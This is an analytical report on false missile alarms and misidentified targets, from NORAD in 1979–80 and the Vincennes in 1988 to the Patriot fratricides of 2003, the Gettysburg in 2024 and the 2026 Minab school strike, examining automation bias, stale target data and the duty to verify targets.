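The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, ran a command post inside a mountain in Colorado to watch for missile attacks. It used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to detect the missiles themselves. NORAD's computers processed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and the command post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

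After a series of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the country's missile warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a second route for the most urgent data. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's version with what the sensors had reported. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD.

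On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning did not look like a local fault because it appeared at all four command posts at once. But all four displays drew on the same NORAD computers, so their agreement was not further evidence of an attack.

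Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that about six minutes after the warning, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

Early press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a member of staff for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Test software had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In response, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that staff no longer had to test software on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting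 Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

The second failure began at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to start their engines, since they would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. SAC's display then cleared, but later showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

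Hart and Goldwater traced the warnings to a failed chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to prove that its lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's analysis was correct, and the error arose only in the outgoing messages. NORAD's staff could not see it because they had no display of what they were sending.

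All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues were partly luck, because a different fault could have produced steady, plausible numbers. The 1979 test data did resemble a real attack, so the sensors' evidence was much more important in that case.

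The effort to end the alarm caused a further alert. To make sure everyone knew there was no attack, the Pentagon's duty officer called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers. Standard procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

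Three days later, staff ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and software to check that each one matched its input. It also removed the missile count from the test message, so a corrupted test could no longer look like an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

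Officials and scholars disagree about how dangerous these events were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had judged the data correctly. Four years after its 1981 report, GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In a text held by the National Security Archive, the Defense Department expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch every false alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

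Sagan's objection is strong, because the officers relied on sensors that showed no launches. On 15 March 1980, between the two failures, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines during training, and one seemed at first to threaten North America. If the chip had failed that day, the direct feeds would have shown real missiles.

The sensors were also sometimes wrong. In a White House memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Checking with a second kind of sensor protects against such errors better than relying on a high confidence rating.

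### The Vincennes and the identification signal

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The flight lasted seven minutes. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

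The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft's position, speed, climb and transponder code. Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft, and its radar could not show the operators how large the aircraft was. This evidence supports only part of the common account that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew ignored it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types and that identifying them remained "a matter for human judgment".

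The recorded data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Flight 655's transponder replied in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can use it too, and Iranian ones had used it while following civilian air routes. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy".

The airliner was labelled an F-14, a fighter flown by Iran, because of a mistake with a separate device for querying transponders. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas. As the symbol moved towards the ship, the device stayed set to receive replies from the area of the airport, because the operator had to move that setting by hand and did not do so for almost 90 seconds. In that time the device picked up a reply with the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation,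 thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal.

The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100, so the supervisor announced an F-14. Another crew member added "F-14" to the track on the large screen in front of the captain. The code 1100 signal was probably genuine, but it belonged to another aircraft. Aegis never linked it to Flight 655, for which it held only the Mode III code throughout.

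Because of the new label, the crew began to address their warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14". An airliner's pilot would have had no reason to answer such a call even if he had heard it. The crew also sent warnings to an "unknown aircraft" on the international frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with his climb to be listening. Rogers counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a threat, although a busy airline pilot would not have replied either.

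Recent experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only 2 were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in one week that July, so airliners were far more common in the air traffic as a whole than among the contacts that ships had found suspicious.

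One officer stood up and correctly told Rogers that the aircraft was "possible COMAIR", meaning it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the suggestion.

### A climbing aircraft that the crew reported as descending

Rogers received the correct altitude until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers in charge, then began reporting that the airliner was descending. But Aegis recorded a steady climb from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

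The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so an officer had to check the numbers on his own console. The captain's adviser on air defence had those numbers directly in front of him but passed the report to Rogers as fact without looking at them. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, since he trusted his colleagues and neglected correct data from a machine. But as in automation bias, he had stopped checking a source that was usually right.

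Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that they may not have concluded this independently, because they shared voice circuits. Some may simply have heard the coordinator, who was reportedly shouting by the end.

Fogarty considered whether the coordinator had given only the distance, which was falling, and listeners had mistaken it for altitude, or whether he had confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes new information to fit what he already expects. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably descend.

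### The reassigned track number

Another explanation concerns the airliner's track number. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the system soon replaced that number with 4131, which had come from the radar of a nearby US frigate, Sides. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asks for an update on 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. The computer had by then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was descending at that speed.

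Fogarty found that track number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once on the data link, so no "crossover" of tracks had occurred. This does not rule out the other account, in which the computer gave an abandoned number to a new aircraft, and his timeline includes some evidence for it. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds and received data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was then flying at about 360 knots, but crew members later remembered a speed of about 445 knots.

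For her 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway compared the recorded data statistically with the crew's recollections. She concluded that the results supported Rogers's explanation and that stress was less important than the Navy had thought. She also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had a stake in the findings.

The reassigned number could plausibly explain the remembered speed and perhaps one report of a descent. It is less clear why the coordinator would have given correct altitudes until the last minute and then followed the wrong aircraft. Investigators could not extract the data from the displays that Rogers and his adviser used, so they could not establish which track either man had called up. If Rogers did receive the Navy jet's data, the data were correct but described the wrong aircraft, as in the earlier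 example of the tanker that inherits a launcher's track number.

### Who could have corrected the captain

The frigate Sides was about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft with its own radar. Two of its crew judged that it was a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. They recalled reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, saw that track 4131 was not behaving like a combat aircraft. He did not tell Rogers because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own.

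Another ship in radio contact with Vincennes therefore had the warning that Vincennes needed. Carlson's assumption was reasonable about the equipment, because Aegis did have better data, but he was in effect deferring to the crew's interpretation of that data.

Rogers also asked the regional commander for permission to fire. The commander agreed, on condition that Vincennes warn the aircraft first. His headquarters had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check the aircraft's identity or altitude, and he based his approval on being told that it was an Iranian F-14. Like the officer in the district example who forwards every flag, he passed the decision on without adding information to it.

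Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Crowe was less sure, because an attacking F-14 could also have climbed, used a civilian code or sent no signal. With correct data, an airliner would have seemed much more likely, but Rogers would still have had to decide how much risk to his crew to accept.

Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screen and using a device whose listening area follows the selected track. Crowe added that a senior air-defence officer should confirm any important report that changes the picture just before firing.

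### Patriot and the aircraft it classified as missiles

Patriot, a US air-defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire interceptors at them. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the system itself misclassified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, and a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot it down, killing both crew.

The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in May 2004. Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The classification rules were very broad because they covered the many types of such missiles found around the world, and the Tornado's flight path fitted the rules. The aircraft's transponder also sent no reply when the battery queried it. The transponder probably had a fault that the pilots could not see. The inquiry concluded that the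 rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Firing early would have made sense against a real missile aimed at their radar, but the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

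The crew also lacked a second source of information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had only a radio link to headquarters through another battery and could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had tracked the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer who saw the apparent missile ordered the launchers to "ready". She had not given an order to fire, and the people involved believed that firing still required another human decision. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the crew switched the launchers to "ready".

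The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot in January 2005. The board found that the system had performed well against ballistic missiles, its main task. It criticised poor transponder identification and the lack of a shared air picture, which could leave a battery isolated. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

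The base rate helps explain how software designed for large missile attacks can become dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones. This is only an illustration, because not every aircraft passed near a battery.

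### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit and survived, and the other jet narrowly escaped. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the carrier group with missiles and drones earlier that night, so the cruiser's crew had good reason to expect more attacks.

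The US Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and the team in his combat information centre could not help him regain it. The investigators also criticised the cruiser's lack of joint training with the rest of the group and the lack of forceful backup, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

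As on Vincennes, better information was available nearby, because other members of the group knew that friendly jets were returning to the carrier. Radar and data links had improved over the intervening 36 years, but somebody still had to connect what those members knew with the symbol on the captain's screen.

### Where the errors began and who could have stopped them

| Event | Where the error began | Source that could correct it | What happened to the correction |
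|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data entered the live computers | Satellites and radars | Officers checked and stood down |
| NORAD, 1980 | A failed chip changed outgoing messages | Direct sensor feeds and NORAD's staff | Officers checked and stood down |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew tied another aircraft's signal to the airliner and misreported its altitude | Consoles on board and the frigate Sides | Nobody used it in time |
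| Tornado, 2003 | Broad rules classified an aircraft as a missile | The wider air picture | The battery lacked the data link |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The system tracked an aircraft as a missile | Units that knew the aircraft's position | It did not reach the battery in time |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The cruiser mistook two aircraft for missiles | Other units in the carrier group | The captain's team did not bring it to bear |

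The NORAD officers had the great advantage of receiving the second source without anyone having to ask for it. Staff at SAC could compare two displays in the same room. An officer on Vincennes who wanted a second source had to look away from the large screen or radio another ship while his own ship was turning sharply and firing its guns. When a correction takes effort to obtain, people are likely to rely on the label already on the screen.

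They also had a precaution they could reverse. SAC could start its bombers' engines, which protected the bombers from a real attack while staff checked the warning, and then shut them down again. The captain of Vincennes had no comparable step once the approaching aircraft was close. He let it pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, but the delay helped only if somebody used it to check the label.

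The Patriot and Vincennes crews were both short of time, but more time would not have been enough in every case. The Patriot crew might have waited without learning anything from headquarters, although the Tornado's own change of course would probably have saved it. The battery needed a data link and narrower rules. On Vincennes, the air-defence adviser could have read the altitude on his console in a few seconds, so the remedy was a habit of checking.

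### What inquiries leave out

Most inquiries follow disasters, so they rarely cover near misses. Fogarty's investigation mentions one. On 8 June 1988 the US frigate Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and immediately came close to another civilian aircraft. The event is on record because air traffic controllers protested and the US embassy apologised.

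The NORAD figures are closer to a full count. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none to the final stage, which would have included the president. By this count, staff dismissed false signs of attack nearly every day. But before June 1980 nobody recorded false messages from the computers and communications equipment, and NORAD's spokesmen could only guess that there were two or three a year.

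Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. If the aircraft approaching Vincennes had been an F-14, the same crew might have been praised for acting quickly, and nobody would have had much reason to investigate the altitude reports. Details such as the officer's call of "possible COMAIR" stand out in an inquiry because readers know he was right, but Rogers heard it among many other reports, most of which pointed the other way.

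Investigators with the same facts disagreed about blame. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser. Crowe thought this unlikely and recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary agreed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summarised early leaks of the findings and blamed the crew, although the display and the identification device had made their mistakes easier to make.

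Insiders also conducted and reviewed the inquiry. Crowe, who reviewed the report, had given the public wrong information after the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his statement that the airliner was diving outside its normal route with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing within that route. Crowe later held Iran principally responsible, partly because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. Fogarty's team had no access to the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which Iran would have had to provide.

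Memory is a weak substitute for recorded data. One crew member on Vincennes clearly remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when the missile hit. The recordings show that it passed that altitude 33 seconds after the hit, while falling into the sea. Vincennes had already reported to headquarters that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending, so a memory formed after the shootdown had become part of the official justification for it.

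Even well-known stories about these events are sometimes linked to the wrong one. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. with a report of some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the Senate report better, since SAC's first false warning on 3 June came at 2.26 a.m. and the failed chip was filling the messages with 2s.

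## The strike on the school at Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had been a school for about ten years, but the US targeting database still listed it as a military site. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders rely on satellite images, a few on-the-record statements and what unnamed officials have told journalists.

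The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the inquiry, who asked for anonymity, described to Bloomberg's reporters an accumulation of small errors and missed opportunities.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that its forces hit the school is strong. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* and said it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Unnamed officials said in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to US forces. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the US attacks. He has testified only that the incident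 "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg.

### The death toll and the number of missiles

Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has the best-documented figures. AP reports that the group identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

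Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths soon after the attack, but later reports attribute to them a figure of either at least 175 or 182 (168 children and 14 adults). In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 US senators cited at least 175 deaths. Bloomberg reported "nearly 200" in June and "more than 150" in September. An exact count is difficult because the explosions left many remains unrecognisable and Iran kept most foreign journalists out.

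The number of missiles is also in dispute. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks struck the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three. The interval between missiles matters because a longer one might have given somebody time to stop the later ones. In Just Security's account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and telephoned parents after the first impact, which would have taken minutes. But a father who was waiting at the door told the Post that two more blasts followed within 5 or 10 seconds. AP's sources also say the calls to parents came before the attack, when staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. If these accounts are right, nobody had time to reconsider between missiles.

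### How the school stayed in the target database

The building once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall later separated it from the base. The Post and its experts found that the wall had been there since 2015 and that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is the best-established part of the story because outsiders can check it without relying on anonymous officials.

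Some US analysts noticed the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also a Bloomberg report, one analyst recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that an analyst had noticed the apparent school and told one other person, and a US official gave AP a similar account. All these sources are anonymous and some may be the same people, so the reports may not be independent.

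The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using images seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and probably the painted playground, so the lack of newer images cannot fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the old images, or somebody did and the observation was not passed on.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering data by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office wrote that the database had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, a more automated system, but the full transition is years behind schedule and both are now in use. A non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg, still treats MIDB as authoritative.

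The same doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so a new school that nobody recorded would be missing from the no-strike list too. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told AP that staff knew the no-strike list was out of date.

Each entry in the target database has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency that must keep the entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either Centcom's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). This uncertainty is a problem because an analyst who notices a playground needs to know who can change the entry. Updating entries is also slow. In 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible, intelligence staff began updating the entries for several thousand old targets there. Even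 with new satellite images, they needed more than a year to update the critical information.

Early reports differed on how the database classified the building. One person told the Post that it was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts agree that the database classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

### The last checks before the attack

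In February, Centcom gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier wars, took several minutes in Maven.

People still reviewed the results. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, writes that confidence in the military label remained high at every stage. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence that the entry was right. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target without discovering that the building labelled as one is a school.

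Target vetting, which is optional, might have exposed the error. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it remains unclear whether anyone began the optional process.

Three sources told CNN that senior officials had been warned in messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The warnings were alerts inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources said commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

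### Four explanations

Officials and journalists have given four main explanations of why a school was among the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours.

| Explanation | Reported fact that supports it | Missing fact that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Old data that people had collected | The analyst's 2019 remark never reached the official database | Who reviewed the entry after 2019, and what they saw |
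| Too much reliance on Maven | Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Whether those staff handled the Minab site, and what Maven showed them |
| Cuts to civilian protection | Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site | How often such teams had caught similar errors |
| Time pressure | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings for "expediency" | How long each reviewer spent on the site |

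The first explanation dominated in March. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades. Officials gave The New York Times (2026) a similar account and thought new technology was unlikely to be a cause.

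This is the best explanation of where the error began, because the wrong label was years old when planners loaded it into Maven, but it does not explain why nobody corrected the label. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. A suitable program might well have found it, but the software Centcom was using passed the site on as a recommended target.

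Bloomberg's September report emphasised the second explanation. The officials said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information, although it is unclear why. If an officer assumed that the record was sound because Maven had not flagged it, she made an error of omission, like the students who missed events when the flight monitor gave no alert.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Even if Palantir is right about who had to keep the data accurate, staff could still have relied on a check that did not exist.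 Just Security raises the concern that software may "launder" an old label by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. To test that, investigators would need to know whether Maven displayed the age of the Minab record.

The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are hard to reconcile. In one, the targeting platform displayed warnings about old intelligence, which would mean commanders overrode them. In the other, staff were waiting for a flag that the software never raised. The accounts could both be true if commanders received a general warning about the target list while staff expected a specific alert about each site. A general warning would not have shown which of hundreds of old entries was now a school.

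The third explanation is that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Officials told Bloomberg that a review by such a team had become routine, though it was not mandatory. But commanders had decided to leave Centcom's team, by then one person, out of planning, so a larger team might not have seen the site either.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) documented the wider cuts in a May report evaluating the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. According to Just Security's summary, regional and other combatant commands had "largely divested" their staff for this work by mid-2025, and the department did not fully carry out any of the plan's objectives. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring its Civilian Protection Center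 of Excellence.

Bryant said that the cuts to this centre stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which is a second way the cuts may have contributed to the strike. But the wrong label had gone uncorrected for years before the cuts, including a period when the teams were larger. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review by the team would have raised doubts about Minab. A review would at least have involved mapping the civilian surroundings, which gives an analyst reason to look beyond the military label.

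Officials said that the demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. According to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. The senators objected that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Both accounts can be right, because planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. The Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. If the school had been on the list for years, the late rush affected only its last review.

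A short deadline also does not rule out a simple check. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare an old satellite image of a site with a recent one, twenty analysts could check 1,000 sites in just over eight hours. Some sites would need much more work, and the images would have to be available, but a quick comparison can reveal changes such as a new wall and playground. The deadline alone therefore does not explain the lack of a check, which also depended on how commanders chose to use the time.

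The four explanations are compatible. On the available evidence, the error began with the old label, and the other three are possible reasons why nobody caught it. Their relative importance is unknown and depends largely on whether anyone looked at a recent image of the building in the days before the strike and, if so, whether they recognised a school.

### What is known about Claude

No public evidence shows that Claude processed the Minab entry. The Post reported that Maven, which was partly powered by Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Post's sources did not distinguish Claude's work from that of the rest of Maven.

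Accounts of Claude's usual role differ. The New York Times reports that Claude worked with other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and did not directly create targets. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder states that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times reports that Claude helped rank targets and draft legal justifications, but names no source.

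Anthropic declined to comment to the Post. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

Even a limited role could have mattered. If Claude summarised the site's file, the summary might have repeated the wrong label as fact. If Claude ranked the site, the ranking might have helped put it on the list for the first day. Or Claude may never have received the file. The Pentagon could probably determine what role Claude played, if any, from records of the prompts and outputs for that target.

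### The UN finding and the US response

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime, as was a US attack on a sports hall in Lamerd the same day. The mission found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

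An earlier Just Security analysis was more cautious. It argued that failing to verify the target broke the law of war, but that a mistake based on old records would probably not meet the Rome Statute's requirement of intent. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. The analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned commanders that the label was wrong. CNN later reported that there had been warnings, which weakens that assumption but does not disprove it, because they reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence in general, not a school in Minab.

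The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and Outlook India reports that the United States denies the mission's claims. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that anybody could ever say what had happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg in September that the United States "does not target civilians". That statement does not address the main allegation, that US forces failed to check whether a building they deliberately attacked was civilian.

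Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the inquiry, which began in March. Unnamed sources say the general submitted a report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The 25 senators demanded the full report by 20 July. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

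Officials disagree about the reason for the delay. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's July report for CNN, quotes sources who accuse the Pentagon of "damage control". They said commanders had never ordered the DIA's usual detailed review of the images and intelligence, and that Centcom had restricted access to interviews with those involved. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

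Other errors may have gone unnoticed. In May, Cooper told a senator that the military was not investigating reports of civilian casualties anywhere except Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). Nobody can therefore calculate an error rate from the school, which is one known error among more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

### Changes to targeting since the strike

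Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before an attack.

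A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. No published figures show how many wrong targets the checks have found or missed. Their value will depend heavily on whether they compare the database entry with separate evidence, such as a school's website or a recent satellite image.

Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a site, someone has to change the entry by hand, or the next planner to use the database may get the same wrong label. The upgrade could also increase the reliance that investigators criticised, because officers now have better reason to expect Maven to find outdated intelligence. They would still need to know which errors it misses.

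## Rules and tested measures for keeping human judgement meaningful

Several people approved the Minab site before the attack, but no public account shows that any of them compared the label with a recent image of the building. Human approval matters only if it can change the outcome when the machine judgement is wrong. The person who approves a target also has to decide whether the attack is lawful and worth the harm it will do, and no classifier can make those decisions.

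### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds all states. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a ship's crew with three minutes to identify an aircraft can do less than planners who have weeks.

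Planners sometimes create their own time pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that chooses a method that leaves less time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Commanders may reply that a fast attack has real military value, such as surprise, but that is a weak defence when the missing check would have taken ten minutes and the planning took weeks.

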